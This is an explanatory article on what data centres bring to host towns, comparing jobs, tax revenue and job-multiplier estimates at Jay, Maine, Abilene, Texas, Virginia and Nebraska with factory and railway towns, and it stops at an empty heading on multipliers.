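# Data centres and local economies: jobs, tax revenue and the comparison with factory and railway towns

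## What a data centre brings to a town, and why it is compared with a factory

A data centre is a building or campus of computers, with its power and cooling equipment, that stores data and runs software for users elsewhere. Data centres have existed for decades, but the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has made them larger and more numerous, and local governments across the United States now have to decide whether they want one. Developers offer jobs and tax revenue, which factories and railways also brought to many towns in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In Jay, Maine, the comparison is especially direct because a proposed data centre would occupy the town's old paper mill.

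### The mill at Jay

International Paper opened the Androscoggin Mill in 1965. The mill employed about 1,500 people at its peak, according to Bassett's *Former Maine paper mill to become data center*. The town where it stands now has 4,674 residents, according to New England Business Media. An explosion badly damaged the mill in 2020, and its last owner, Pixelle Specialty Solutions, shut it three years later, according to The Maine Monitor's *Proposed Maine data center ban would kill plans*. The town lost hundreds of jobs and 22% of its tax revenue when the mill closed, the Miami Herald reported.

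Godfrey Forest Products had earlier planned another factory on the site, to make oriented strand board, a building panel of pressed wood strands. The state expected about 125 jobs, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Plans for Construction of Manufacturing Facility*. Federal tariffs then undermined the company's financing, the site's developer, Tony McDonald, said at a town meeting that Neal covered for The Maine Monitor. McDonald's group, JGT2 Redevelopment, turned to a data centre instead.

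McDonald told the town's select board in March 2026 that the project would cost $550 million "just in real estate", employ 800 to 1,000 people during construction and leave 125 to 150 long-term jobs, according to the Town of Jay's *Selectboard Minutes* (2026). That comes to roughly $4 million of property for each permanent job, excluding the computers. The permanent staff would be about a tenth of the mill's peak workforce but no smaller than the staff of the strand board plant, so the difference between factories and data centres only partly explains the drop from the mill's peak.

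In spring 2026 the Maine Legislature passed LD 307, a bill to stop state and municipal permits until November 2027 for data centres with an electrical load of 20 megawatts or more. It would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country, and *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that up to ten other states were considering similar measures. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April. In her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), she called a moratorium appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project in Jay, where she expected more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and substantial property tax. Legislators let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council on data centres by executive order (Maine Governor's Office, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center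 Advisory Council*).

The project stalled anyway two months later, in June, when Sentinel Data Centers, the company that was to occupy the mill, pulled out. Melanie Sachs, the legislator who had sponsored the moratorium, said the promised benefits had seemed "overstated at best", according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). JGT2 revived the plan on 9 November with new permit applications, according to Valigra's *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (2026). The *Sentinel* page in Baxtel's industry directory lists the company as a partner again. Governor-elect Hannah Pingree responded that Jay should not be a "testing ground", according to Valigra's *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’* (2026). JGT2 has scheduled an open house for residents on 10 December, according to The Maine Monitor's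 *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*. At the start of December 2026, the data centre is still a proposal, so all its job figures are forecasts.

### What is in the building, and why so few people work there

A data centre holds rows of computers, called servers, mounted in racks. Some run on general-purpose processors and others on the graphics processors that AI needs. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, lists the other equipment: fibre-optic cables and switches that move data in and out, batteries and backup generators for power cuts, and cooling equipment that runs constantly because the servers give off intense heat.

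Most of the money invested in a data centre can go into the servers rather than the building. *The Economics of Data Centers*, a guide for communities from Oklahoma State University Extension, gives the example of a $100 million building with $400 million of servers inside it. The servers need little labour to run. When someone opens a web page, switches direct the request to the right server, which finds or computes the answer and sends it back without an employee's involvement, usually in less than a tenth of a second. Unlike a factory, a data centre does not take in raw materials by lorry or send out finished goods by rail. Its permanent staff look after the computers, the building and its utilities, and that work does not grow in proportion to the value of the equipment.

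Two kinds of data centre matter most for host towns. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one that a cloud or AI company runs for its own computing; Scott puts the minimum at 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet. In a colocation data centre, the owner rents space and power to other companies. The Sun Journal describes the Jay project as colocation, and McDonald assured the select board that it was not a big hyperscale centre. But it would not be small. Bruns, in *Shutdown 2.0*, reports a million square feet and 82 megawatts of available power, about twice the 40 megawatts that Scott gives as the average for American data centres in 2025. The two kinds differ mainly in who uses the computers, which also affects who pays tax on them, since in a colocation data centre the landlord may own the building and the tenants the servers.

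Jay's plan is part of a national boom in data centre construction. US spending on it reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, almost double the rate a year earlier, as Peck reports in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). Spending on factory construction is still higher, at $170.2 billion in September, but it had fallen by 17% in a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026). A town seeking a large industrial investor is therefore more likely than before to be offered a data centre.

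### Local taxes and who collects them

A factory town depends mainly on one plant or one manufacturing industry for its employment and income, as Jay did in the mill's best years. A company town is a factory or mining town where the employer also owns much of the housing, shops or services, so workers pay part of their wages back to the employer through rent or purchases. In either kind of town, the plant can be a large taxpayer as well as a large employer. The main promised benefit of data centres is the tax they pay.

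American local governments rely heavily on property tax. One bill often covers several of them at once, with the county, the city or town and the school district each taking a share. States rely more on sales and income taxes. A data centre can owe three main taxes that concern its host town:

| Tax | What it falls on | Who usually receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax on land and buildings | The assessed value of the site, every year | County, city or town, and school district |
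| Equipment tax | The assessed value of servers and other business machinery, every year | The same local governments, in states that allow the tax |
| Sales tax | Servers, building materials and other goods, at purchase | The state, and in many places the county or city too |

The equipment tax is the least familiar of these to most householders. American law often calls it business personal property tax, where "personal" means movable, unlike land and buildings. For a data centre, it can raise more than the tax on the building. In the Oklahoma example, a tax of 1% of value would raise $5 million in the first year if it covered the building and the servers, and $1 million if it covered only the building.

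Governments often agree to collect less tax from data centres. An abatement cuts a project's property tax for a set number of years. A state sales tax exemption lets data centres buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. Some local governments accept a negotiated payment in lieu of taxes. This payment is predictable, but Oklahoma State University Extension warns that it is often lower than the ordinary tax bill. One government may give up revenue while another gains it. If a state waives sales tax to attract a project, for example, much of the resulting property tax may go to one county and its schools.

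In Maine, Mills signed a separate law in 2026 that bars new data centres from certain state tax exemptions, according to New England Business Media. McDonald has said the Jay project is not asking for special tax breaks.

### Two routes from a site to a town

A large site can support a town through wages or taxes. Workers spend part of their pay on local housing, shops and services, and those businesses may hire in turn. How much of the pay reaches the town depends on how many workers there are and where they live and shop. A mill with 1,500 employees has an advantage here over a data centre with 150. Construction crews are much larger than the permanent staff, but Oklahoma State University Extension notes that specialised contractors from elsewhere fill many of the building jobs, and they take part of their pay home.

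Construction jobs and permanent jobs can be added together if both are measured in job-years. A job-year is one person employed full-time for one year. If 900 people built the Jay data centre over two years, a period chosen only for illustration, they would supply 1,800 job-years. A permanent staff of 125 to 150 would take between 12 and 14 years to supply as many. A headline figure of 1,050 jobs, the sum of the 900 and the 150, would combine temporary and permanent jobs.

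McDonald's figures for Jay are for gross jobs, which are those at a project and its suppliers. Net jobs are the change the project makes to total local employment, after subtracting losses elsewhere. If a data centre hires an electrician away from a local contractor who cannot find a replacement, gross jobs rise by one but net jobs stay the same, although the electrician may well earn more.

Tax revenue from a data centre benefits a town through public budgets instead of wages. Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, estimated that a $550 million valuation would yield more than $6 million a year in property tax at the current rate, or nearly $1,300 per resident, with further revenue from equipment. The town would receive this money whether the technicians lived in Jay or commuted from another county. The local school district also expects to gain from the larger tax base, The Maine Monitor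 reported.

How much a town gains from tax revenue depends on how assessors value the property, which exemptions the law allows and what officials do with the money. They can hire teachers, mend roads or cut everyone else's tax bill. LaFreniere said the revenue would ease the tax increases residents had absorbed since the mill closed. That would help property owners in Jay at once, but a former mill worker who needs a job would gain much less unless the town spent the money on something that employed people. The mill had supported Jay through both jobs and tax revenue, while the data centre would do so mostly through tax revenue.

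### Who compares data centres with factories and railways

Some state laws already treat data centres like factories. In 2025, Louisiana classified data centres as serving an "industrial purpose", which, as Scott explains, gave them access to incentives and financing tools that the state had traditionally used to attract manufacturing plants.

Supporters of data centres usually compare them with factories in terms of public money. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that people should judge a data centre like any other industrial project, and that it is then one of the better deals available. It concedes that a big car plant can bring thousands of jobs and a data centre at most a few hundred. But it adds that a smaller workforce also means less traffic and less demand for police and road repairs, so more of the tax revenue is left over. This is a sound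 point about a town's budget, but it is no help to people who wanted the data centre for jobs.

Critics who compare data centres with factories object that a data centre can use as much land, power and water as a factory while employing fewer of the town's residents. In Lewiston, Maine, some residents worried that a data centre planned for an old mill would employ a dozen people or fewer, who would not necessarily have to live in the state. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* (2026) notes, however, that a place with a shrinking working-age population may see a large taxpayer with a small staff as its best way to pay for services. How much the small number of jobs matters therefore depends partly on whether a town needs jobs or tax revenue more.

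The railway comparison is more often about the size of the investment. The planning association cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which the projected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta equals 2.1% of American gross domestic product, against an average of 2.0% a year for railways in the 1850s. The comparison is loose, because it sets one year of spending by four companies against a ten-year average for a whole industry. National totals also don't show what any one town will get. For local effects, the association compares data centres with newer kinds of development, namely big-box stores, e-commerce warehouses and solar farms. Like data centres, warehouses and solar farms in particular occupy a lot of land with few workers on it, and have met opposition from people living nearby.

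## Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The jobs promised at Jay are still forecasts, but a much larger project at Abilene, Texas, is further along. Abilene has just over 100,000 people and is about three hours' drive west of Dallas. In 2024 work began outside the city on a campus that soon became the first site of Stargate, a venture led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres for AI. The campus now has eight buildings. Oracle, which owns the AI chips inside them, has published counts of the construction workers, and reporters have followed rents and wages in the city since the crews arrived.

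### From cleared land to running servers

The Abilene site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which contractors expanded in 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Mortenson, one of the construction companies, moved a main power transformer there from a nearby substation. By the end of May 2024, crews were clearing land for the first two buildings.

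The trades on a data centre site follow one another, with some overlap. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit body, lists them. Surveyors and machine operators prepare the ground, and other crews put up steel frames and concrete walls. Electricians install cabling, equipment and generators, while pipefitters and air-conditioning technicians install the pipes and cooling machinery. Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a single building at the height of construction.

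At Abilene, contractors enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks, so the indoor trades could start early. They made the metal wall panels off site in only four types and fixed 672 of them to each building, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

The indoor work takes much longer. Epoch AI's satellite images show that the fourth building had a complete roof in September 2025 and about 80% of its chillers (the machines that cool the water or air) in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in May, eight months after the roof was complete. Electricians and pipefitters therefore have far more work on each building than the crews who put up its walls. Local housebuilders and repair firms need electricians and pipefitters too.

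Servers arrive last. Oracle began delivering them to the first building at Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that the building was fully running by late September, about 16 months after the land clearing. That is within the 12 to 18 months that JLARC gives for a typical data centre building, although each building at Abilene is about twice as large.

### How phases prolong the work

A campus keeps builders in a town longer than a single building would, because developers start new buildings before they finish the earlier ones. In late September 2025, the first building at Abilene was running while crews finished the second, installed chillers at the third and worked under the new roof of the fourth. Electricians could move from one building to the next without leaving town.

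Crusoe, which built the campus, started on the other six buildings in March 2025 (Crusoe 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November 2026, almost two and a half years after the land clearing. Crusoe is also adding a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene for Microsoft, and Converge Digest reports that its first building is due by mid-2027. The third phase of the Abilene site is due to be finished in December 2027, according to Texas Contractor. If the schedule holds, builders will have been there for about three and a half years. JLARC found that a full campus in Virginia can take five years or more to build.

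The overlap also makes the workforce larger. Crusoe had about 2,000 people on the site each day in March 2025 and expected the number to reach nearly 5,000. By September there were more than 6,400, according to an Oracle fact sheet (2025). *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, a post by an Oracle executive (Souders 2026), gives a peak of up to 9,000. Crusoe's forecast of construction workers was much too low, although developers are often accused of exaggerating jobs. A city that planned its housing around that forecast would have prepared for little more than half of the peak workforce.

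Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Richland Parish, northeast Louisiana, has grown in a similar way. Meta broke ground in December 2024. In early July 2026 roughly 5,000 people were building the campus, and Meta expected to keep about 500 permanent workers (Quartz, 2026). Within days the company announced another $40 billion of investment (Hawkins, 2026, *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project*). Governor Jeff Landry then said the project would create 7,500 construction jobs and more than 1,000 permanent ones (Wright, 2026, *Quiet Louisiana parish on edge over Meta's plans*).

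The expansion thus doubled the promised permanent staff and delayed the builders' departure. That timing matters a great deal to local businesses such as Kayla Caskey's park for recreational vehicles (RVs), where construction workers can live in caravans and motorhomes. She opened it on land passed down from her grandparents, and she knows her tenants will not stay forever, according to Woodall's Campground Magazine's *La. Park Benefits From Meta’s $27B Data Center Proj* (2026). Each new phase of construction gives her more time to earn back what she spent.

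### Where the builders live

The 9,000 workers in Abilene amount to about one for every eleven or twelve residents. *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) reports that thousands of the workers came from other states, though the exact share is uncertain. Quartz cites research on earlier boomtowns in the American West in which about 60% of the workers came from outside the area. In those towns, the whole construction workforce turned over once or twice a year.

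Gene Reed, the head of the Abilene Housing Authority, told Chow that Abilene was short of about 5,600 homes before the data centre. The newcomers filled the motels and RV parks, and in the summer of 2025 the city council hurriedly approved two more parks, with room for thousands of people. Some workers slept in their cars. The average rent on Zillow reached $2,395 a month by February 2026, $1,000 more than a year earlier. By August it was almost $2,600, more than in Austin, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026).

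This benefited landlords and homeowners with rooms to let, but made it harder for poorer tenants to find homes. The housing authority gives low-income residents rent vouchers, which generally expire if the holder cannot find a home within 90 days. About 80% of holders used to find one in time, but Reed said the figure had fallen to closer to 50%. Michael Prado, who works at a local shelter, told Hunt and colleagues that families with children had begun to arrive there after losing their homes. He was also getting calls from data centre workers, including some who had lost their jobs and were stuck in the city. Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live for the autumn, and it decided to reopen a hall of residence it had planned to demolish.

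The $1,000 rise in one year is hard to explain without the thousands of construction workers who were arriving at the time, though Prado was not sure that the data centre was to blame. The city's three universities and air force base also put pressure on housing, and The Texas Tribune notes that a planned expansion of the base is tightening supply.

Abilene is probably an extreme case. Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* compared American counties with and without large data centres and found only a modest rise in home prices on average. Few of those counties had close to 9,000 builders next to a city of Abilene's size. The city has since approved a 1,000-unit housing project, which should help permanent residents, but if the homes are finished after most of the builders have left, they will have done little to relieve the shortage the builders caused.

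The extra spending in shops was uneven too. Hunt and colleagues found that a brewery in the city centre had many customers from the site, while staff at a theatre, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had noticed no increase.

### What happens to local wages

Data centre construction workers compete for housing, and their skills are also needed to build it. Scotty Wristen, an electrical contractor in Abilene, pays around $20 an hour. Data centre projects offer closer to $35, plus overtime and a daily expense allowance, according to Construction Owners. Some of the electricians who left Wristen for the data centre had been with the firm for five or eight years, but Wristen said he didn't blame them.

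Those electricians got a raise of about 75% before overtime, which may be the largest benefit the project has brought to any group of residents. Wristen lost workers it had trained, and the area has a net gain in jobs only if Wristen can replace them.

Gene Lantrip, who builds houses in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that a house now takes two months longer than it did before the data centres. The project therefore worsens the housing shortage both by bringing in people who need homes and by drawing away the electricians who would wire new ones.

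Larger labour markets can adjust by training more workers. In Northern Virginia, where data centres have been under construction for many years, an electrical workers' union told JLARC that it had expanded its apprenticeship courses from 300 people to 500. Electricians there start at about $24 an hour and can earn about $56 once fully trained, or $116,000 a year without overtime. When one data centre is finished, many move to the next without leaving the state. An electrician can therefore make a career of temporary construction jobs near a large cluster of data centres, but not in a town with a single campus once the last phase is complete.

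### The permanent staff

A data centre employs fewer people once it is running than it does during construction. JLARC gives the example of a 250,000-square-foot data centre with about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centres have one worker for every 650 square feet.

About half of the 50 work directly for the data centre company or, in a colocation centre, for its tenants. They include facility managers, engineers, maintenance staff and the technicians who look after the computers. The other half are contractors who work at the building full-time, such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. A data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical parts that wear out, so it needs some of the same trades as a construction site, in much smaller numbers. Oracle (2026) also lists logistics specialists at its own campuses.

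Many of these people work in shifts, because the servers run all the time. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If all 50 workers in JLARC's example shared the shifts equally, about 12 would be in the building at any moment. This may be one reason a finished data centre can look almost empty to its neighbours.

The pay is good in Virginia, where JLARC puts the average for employees and contractors at about $100,000 a year. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (January 2026) gives an average of nearly $120,000 for recently added jobs. Salaries may be lower elsewhere. Abilene's tax agreements with the developers, which Chow reviewed, require a wage of only $57,600, although the employers may well pay more.

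Some of the jobs will also go to people who don't already live nearby. Quartz reports that in a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research organisation, 51% of operators said they had trouble finding qualified candidates. Lightcast (2026), a company that analyses labour markets, found that workers in related occupations could move into these jobs, but most would need more training in areas such as networking and electrical systems. Oracle says it is developing training for Abilene residents. Lightcast also warns that operators may do more maintenance remotely, which would ease their shortage of workers but leave fewer jobs in the town.

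### Promises and headcounts

When President Donald Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, he said the whole national venture would create "over 100,000 American jobs" (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Published figures for permanent jobs at Abilene alone range from 57 to nearly 1,700.

| Figure for permanent jobs | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | Agreement signed by Lancium, the site's principal developer, reported by Quartz | The minimum that Lancium must provide in return for a limit on its taxable value |
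| About 100 | Development Corporation of Abilene, reported by Quartz | Skilled jobs in the first phase |
| More than 400 | City tax agreements, reported by Chow | A condition of the project's tax breaks |
| 1,000 | Oracle, reported by Hunt and colleagues | Long-term jobs once the project is complete |
| Nearly 1,700 | Oracle's 2025 fact sheet | The campus and a nearby expansion |

These five numbers are less contradictory than they look, because they refer to different things, and none is a count of people at work. The 57 that critics often quote is a legal minimum from one developer's agreement, not a forecast. Oracle's 1,700 includes jobs in buildings outside the original eight.

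JLARC's ratio of one worker for every 5,000 square feet gives a rough check on the Abilene figures. The eight buildings there have about 4 million square feet, so they would need about 800 people, of whom about 400 would be direct employees and the rest contractors. Oracle's figure of 1,000 is therefore high but believable, while a permanent staff of 57 is too low to be believable. The ratio comes from ordinary data centres in Virginia, and buildings packed with AI servers may need more or fewer people for the same floor area. At the same ratio, Jay's million square feet would need about 200 workers, more than the 125 to 150 that the developer there has forecast.

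The ratio may overstate permanent jobs. JLARC estimated that Virginia's data centres had just over 8,000 full-time workers, including contractors, in fiscal 2023. The state had about 340 data centre buildings in 2024, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University. That is about 24 workers per building, about half the 50 in JLARC's example. Many of the buildings are probably smaller than 250,000 square feet, and some opened between the two dates. Still, 50 workers seems more typical of a large, busy building than of an average one.

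Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, where construction began in 2017, has been open for some years. It had more than 1,300 builders at its peak and has created more than 300 permanent jobs, according to a caption with Bahar and Wright's article. That is about four builders for each permanent worker. The ratio is nine in Oracle's figures for Abilene and, before the expansion, ten in the July figures for Richland Parish. Microsoft expects to employ up to 600 people at La Porte, Indiana, after a construction peak of 2,000. If it employs all 600, the ratio there will be about three.

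Comparisons between construction jobs and permanent jobs depend heavily on how fast a company builds. If Crusoe had built the eight buildings at Abilene one after another, it would have needed far fewer builders at a time and ended with the same permanent staff. The ratio would have looked much better, but the lasting benefit to the city would have been no larger.

The number of permanent staff is a more useful figure. Lightcast gives a typical range of 50 to 400, and *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports dozens to a few hundred for large hyperscale centres. Oracle (2026) says its AI sites typically have more than a thousand workers "as operations begin, grow, and evolve over time", but does not say when a site reaches that number. A few of the newest campuses may well reach a thousand because they are many times larger than a typical data centre, but a town offered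 one or two buildings should expect something closer to Lightcast's range.

### What Virginia's totals count

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its job totals are among the most widely quoted. JLARC commissioned an economic model that used spending from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2023 to estimate that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year in the state. Construction accounted for 59,000 of these jobs, or about 80%, and running the finished centres accounted for 15,000.

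Both numbers include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their pay. Without those, the construction figure falls to 35,000, made up of 28,000 construction workers and 7,000 people who make or install equipment. The operations figure falls to 4,400, much lower than JLARC's other estimate of just over 8,000 people working in the buildings, because it leaves out full-time contractors.

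GMU CARE argues that supporters and opponents both misuse these figures. Supporters can quote the 74,000 as if the jobs were permanent, while opponents can quote the 50 people who work in a finished building and leave out the workers who built it. The 59,000 construction jobs are an annual average, so they last only while companies keep building at the same pace. JLARC notes that Virginia's data centre industry would have to keep growing to maintain the same economic benefit. If construction stopped, most of the 74,000 jobs would disappear, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

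Virginia also collects reports from the data centre operators that use its sales tax exemption. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, the operators reported investing $48.6 billion and adding 1,610 jobs in fiscal 2025. Their total direct employment rose by only 1,440, from 7,955 to 9,395, partly because some operators reported fewer workers than before. The state did not independently check these figures.

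Dividing the $48.6 billion investment by the 1,610 added jobs gives about $30 million per job. This figure is misleading because about $33.2 billion of the money, or 68%, went on servers and other equipment and software exempt from sales tax. Operators typically replace their equipment about every five years, and the same technicians look after the new servers, so a large investment may add no jobs. Adding servers to a half-empty building can have much the same effect.

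Spending on land, site work and buildings came to $14.3 billion, or about $9 million for each of the 1,610 added jobs. The spending and the job count don't fully match, because some of the money paid for buildings that were still under construction and did not yet have their permanent staff. The job count also excludes the workers building them.

The calculation is cleaner for a new campus, since none of the spending replaces anything. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. That is about $31 million per job with Oracle's 1,000 permanent workers, or $78 million with the 400 in the tax agreements. The Virginia figure is a poor measure of the cost of creating a job in Virginia, but it happens to be close to the cost per permanent worker of a very large AI campus.

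### Adding the two kinds of work together

To compare the two kinds of work in job-years, suppose for illustration that a data centre needs an average of 900 builders for two years and then employs 50 people for twenty:

| | People | Years | Job-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |
| Operation | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Construction accounts for 1,800 of the 2,800 job-years, or almost two-thirds, and the permanent staff would need 36 years to match that. The figure of 900 construction workers has to be an average over the whole two years, because employment is at its peak for only part of that time. Using JLARC's peak of 1,500 would raise the construction total to 3,000 job-years, which is far too high.

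Oracle's figures for Abilene show how large the difference between construction and permanent employment can be. Builders had worked nearly 20 million hours there by late June 2026, according to Souders. At 2,000 hours for a year of full-time work, that is nearly 10,000 job-years, which a permanent staff of 1,000 would take about ten years to supply and a staff of 400 about 25. The construction workforce had averaged the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time workers since land clearing began, with a peak of 9,000.

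These totals include workers who live elsewhere. Suppose that 40% of the builders in the illustration live locally, which would match the boomtown research, and that 90% of the permanent staff do, which is a guess. Residents would then get 720 job-years from construction and 900 from operation, so the permanent jobs would give them more work even though construction would provide more in total.

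## How forecasts count jobs beyond the site

A data centre also supports jobs at the firms that supply it and at the shops where its workers spend their pay. Nobody can count these jobs directly, because a shop assistant in Abilene serves construction workers along with everyone else. Economists estimate them, usually with an input-output model, a large table of what each industry buys from every other. Most of the big job totals that developers and state agencies quote come from these models.

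### From spending to jobs

The calculation starts with direct spending, meaning what the data centre pays for wages, electricity, maintenance and other services. Its suppliers use some of that money to pay their own workers and suppliers, which supports indirect jobs. Workers at the data centre and its suppliers spend their wages at shops, restaurants and clinics, which supports induced jobs. Those businesses spend money too, so the process repeats. Each round is smaller than the last because some of the money leaves the area through taxes, savings and purchases from firms elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage.

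If a share *r* of each round stays in the area for the next one, the rounds add up to a simple formula:

total local spending = first-round local spending ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose a data centre and its 50 employees together spend $10 million a year at local businesses, and *r* is 30%. The second round of spending is $3 million, the third is $0.9 million, and the total over all rounds is $10 million ÷ 0.7, or about $14.3 million. If local businesses employ one person for every $150,000 of sales, that total supports 95 further jobs. If only $5 million reaches local businesses in the first round, it supports 48. A real model does the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once.

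The local multiplier is the number of further local jobs that follow from each job at a new employer. In the first version of the example, it is 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9. In many publications the multiplier also includes the original job, which would make it 2.9 here, so figures from different sources are easy to confuse.

Leakage depends heavily on the size of the area. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln Bureau of Business Research's *Economic and Fiscal Impacts of Sarpy County Data Centers* (2019) covers four large data centres near Omaha, including the Facebook (now Meta) campus, which was then under construction. The economist Eric Thompson, who directs the bureau, estimated the effect of running them on three areas:

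| Area | Data centre jobs | Further jobs | Further jobs per data centre job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpy County | 430 | 773 | 1.8 |
| Omaha metropolitan area (Nebraska part) | 430 | 1,299 | 3.0 |
| Nebraska | 430 | 1,469 | 3.4 |

The forecast number of jobs beyond the site is almost twice as high for the whole of Nebraska as for Sarpy County alone, because many suppliers are in neighbouring counties and the power stations are further away still. A single town is smaller than the county, so it would normally gain even fewer of these jobs.

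Some construction spending also leaves the local economy, mainly through equipment purchases. Thompson counted only about $2.1 billion of the four data centres' $4.05 billion cost as local spending. In its model of Virginia, which has no major server manufacturer, JLARC counted all spending on buildings and site work as local, but only a quarter of spending on equipment and software, and none of the spending on land.

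### Virginia's additional jobs

Virginia's 2026 filing shows how much the result depends on the model's inputs. Operators that used the state's sales tax exemption reported 9,395 direct jobs in fiscal 2025. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), a state agency, estimated that these operators' investment supported 22,107 "additional" jobs, a local multiplier of about 2.35 additional jobs per direct job. The Virginia Department of Taxation published a total of 31,502.

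The multiplier was almost exactly the same the year before, when VEDP added 18,753 jobs to 7,955 direct jobs. Investment grew by 52% between the two years, but the additional jobs grew by only 18%, in line with the direct jobs. The figure of 22,107 additional jobs is in effect the number of direct jobs multiplied by a constant, so it would not show whether Virginia's suppliers had hired more or fewer people that year.

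VEDP used IMPLAN, a widely used input-output program that has no separate category for data centres. The nearest category includes many other computing businesses, which spend their money very differently. JLARC reported that electricity made up less than 1% of output and pay 24% in the version of the category it examined. Data centres spend about 40% of their operating costs on electricity and 15% on pay. When JLARC's modellers raised the electricity share to 40%, the multiplier for operations fell by about 20%, because power stations employ few people relative to their revenue. VEDP made a similar adjustment.

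VEDP used the payroll share to estimate the data centres' total spending. If payroll is 15% of total spending, then total spending is about 6.67 times payroll. But according to the filing, VEDP multiplied labour income by 66.6666, "based on the assumption that payroll is 15% of total spending". That multiplier corresponds to a payroll share of 1.5%.

If the 9,395 workers earned about $120,000 each, their payroll would be $1.1 billion. Total spending would then be about $7.5 billion with the correct factor and $75 billion with the printed one. The $75 billion figure is far more than the $48.6 billion the same operators invested that year. The printed factor would also have made the model's estimate of supplier jobs roughly ten times as high.

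The mistake is probably in the text, not the calculation. JLARC's model used the same 15% share with the correct factor and produced 2.39 additional jobs per direct job, very close to VEDP's 2.35. Still, a legislator who followed the method described in the filing could not reproduce its result.

The treatment of contractors may matter more. The model already counts contractors as supplier jobs, so JLARC removed them by halving the job numbers that operators reported before using them. VEDP entered the full number. If contractors hold half of the 9,395 jobs, the same multiplier gives a total of about 15,750, half the published figure.

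### Gross jobs and idle workers

The economist Michael Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, objects that input-output models count gross jobs, not net ones. They treat every vacancy at a data centre as an extra job for the region, as if idle workers were always available to fill it. Such a model would not subtract the electricians Scotty Wristen's firm lost in Abilene. The models also leave out price changes. If a project pushes up wages and rents, other employers may hire fewer people or move away.

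Input-output models include jobs at distant suppliers, which studies that compare counties can miss. VEDP points to recent supplier projects across Virginia, including Tate in Russell County and Modine Manufacturing in Rockbridge County, both far from the main cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia. If a researcher used counties like these as the comparison group, their supplier jobs would make data centres' effect on jobs look smaller than it is. In the Nebraska model, nearly half of the additional jobs were outside Sarpy County.

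This makes input-output models more useful to a state government than to a town, which gains little from a factory job 300 miles away. Hicks's main objection still applies, because suppliers may also hire people who already have jobs.

### A national estimate and a county one

The largest job totals come from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. PwC estimates that the industry directly provided 1,005,080 jobs in 2024 and supported another 4.5 million, or about 4.5 for each direct job. Capital spending on construction and equipment accounts for 1.7 million of the supported jobs, and those last only while the spending continues. Operations alone support about 2.8 additional jobs for each direct job.

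PwC's state figures show that about 30% of the 4.5 million jobs are in a different state from the data centre activity that supports them. A council that multiplied 50 promised jobs by 4.5 would therefore expect far too many permanent local jobs. PwC describes the 4.5 million as jobs the industry supports, not jobs it has newly created.

The count of direct jobs depends on a broad definition of the industry, which includes data centre services that other kinds of IT firm provide. PwC counts 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia, about five times the number that operators reported to the state. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) puts national direct employment in 2023 at 603,900, while the 2026 edition gives 1,004,780 for the same year. Most of the increase probably comes from the new definition.

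Thompson's total for Nebraska, 1,899 jobs including those at the data centres, is much smaller than PwC's, mainly because he starts with 430 direct jobs at four named sites and PwC starts with 4,600 across the state. His multiplier is slightly higher, at 3.4 further jobs in the state for each data centre job from operations alone. PwC's figures for 2024 imply about 3.1, even with capital spending included. Thompson also had a client with an interest in the result, the Sarpy County Economic Development Corporation.

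Hicks understates the Nebraska estimate by quoting 154 construction jobs and 37 operating jobs as the effect of one data centre. Those figures are for a wind farm in Dixon County that was to supply the Facebook campus with power.

Thompson's forecast of direct jobs has been fairly accurate. He expected most of the 430 jobs to be at the Facebook campus, which now has more than 300. The 1,469 further jobs are much harder to check.

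### Multipliers from past employment

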